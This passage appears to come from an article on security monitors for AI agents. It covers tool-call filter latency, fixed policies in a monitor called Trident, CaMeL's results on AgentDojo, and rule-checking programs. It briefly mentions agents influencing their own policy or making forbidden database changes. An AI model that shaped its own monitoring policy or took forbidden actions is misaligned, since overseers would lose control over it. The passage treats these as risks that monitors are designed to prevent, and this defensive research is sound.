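The agent has to wait while the monitor checks each tool call. Microsoft estimates that Azure's filter takes 50 to 100 milliseconds. At that speed, an agent that made 100 tool calls would wait a total of 5 to 10 seconds. This would hardly matter in a task that takes an hour, but it could be annoying in a live conversation. Simple rules should run faster than a classifier.

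The loss of flexibility is usually more serious. A fixed policy covers only what its author foresaw, so it can't interpret an unusual request as a model can. When a call matches no rule in the policy but passes a set of basic rules, *Trident*'s monitor asks the user. It doesn't ask a model to write a new rule, because the agent could then influence its own policy. An agent working overnight would have to wait until morning, and a user who gets too many questions may start approving calls without reading them.

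CaMeL is a system that plans only from the user's trusted request and tracks the source of every piece of data. *ConfGuard* reports that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. An unrestricted agent would also fail some of the remaining 23%, so CaMeL's security restrictions don't account for all of those failures.

Outside checks can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small programs that compared each proposed action with the rules and the current database. These checks could raise the success rate on a benchmark that let agents break the rules and graded only the final state of the database. Without the checks, an agent could make a forbidden change, receive no error, and continue with a task it could no longer complete correctly.
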